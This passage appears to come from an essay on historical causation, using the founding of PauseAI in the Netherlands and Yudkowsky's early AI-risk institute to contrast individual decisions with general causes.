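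The same reasoning makes PauseAI's Dutch origin less puzzling. If half of those people lived in the United States, a fifth in Britain and the rest in many smaller countries, there would be a 30% chance that the first founder came from one of the smaller countries. The Netherlands alone might have had a 2% chance, but that low figure is not by itself a reason to look for something special about the country, because a founding in some small country would have been fairly likely.

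General causes explain why the number of potential founders grew and why each became more likely to act. PauseAI was not the only group to appear in the spring of 2023, so somebody would probably have started one that year even if its founder, Joep Meindertsma, had kept his job. The groups may have been reacting to the same open letter, and a shared reaction to a public event is also a general cause.

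One person's decision probably mattered much more in 2000, when very few people were both worried about superintelligent machines and willing to start an organisation. Without Yudkowsky, the first institute might have been the one at Oxford in 2005. Bostrom had published a paper on the ethics of advanced AI in 2003, but his work might have developed differently without his exchanges with Yudkowsky in the online circles they shared. AI became central to the Oxford institute only in about 2011, so Yudkowsky's decision may have brought forward the first organisation devoted to the subject by ten years or more. General causes still help to explain what kind of organisation it was. Its founders had little money and no official forum to address, so they ran a website and a mailing list and paid one modest salary.

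Where an organisation happens to start can have a lasting effect on where it grows. Most of PauseAI's chapters are in Europe, partly because the man who opened its Discord server lived in the Netherlands and the first organisers could travel cheaply within Europe to help new groups. A researcher who mapped the chapters in 2026 might look for the cause in European politics and miss this part of the explanation.
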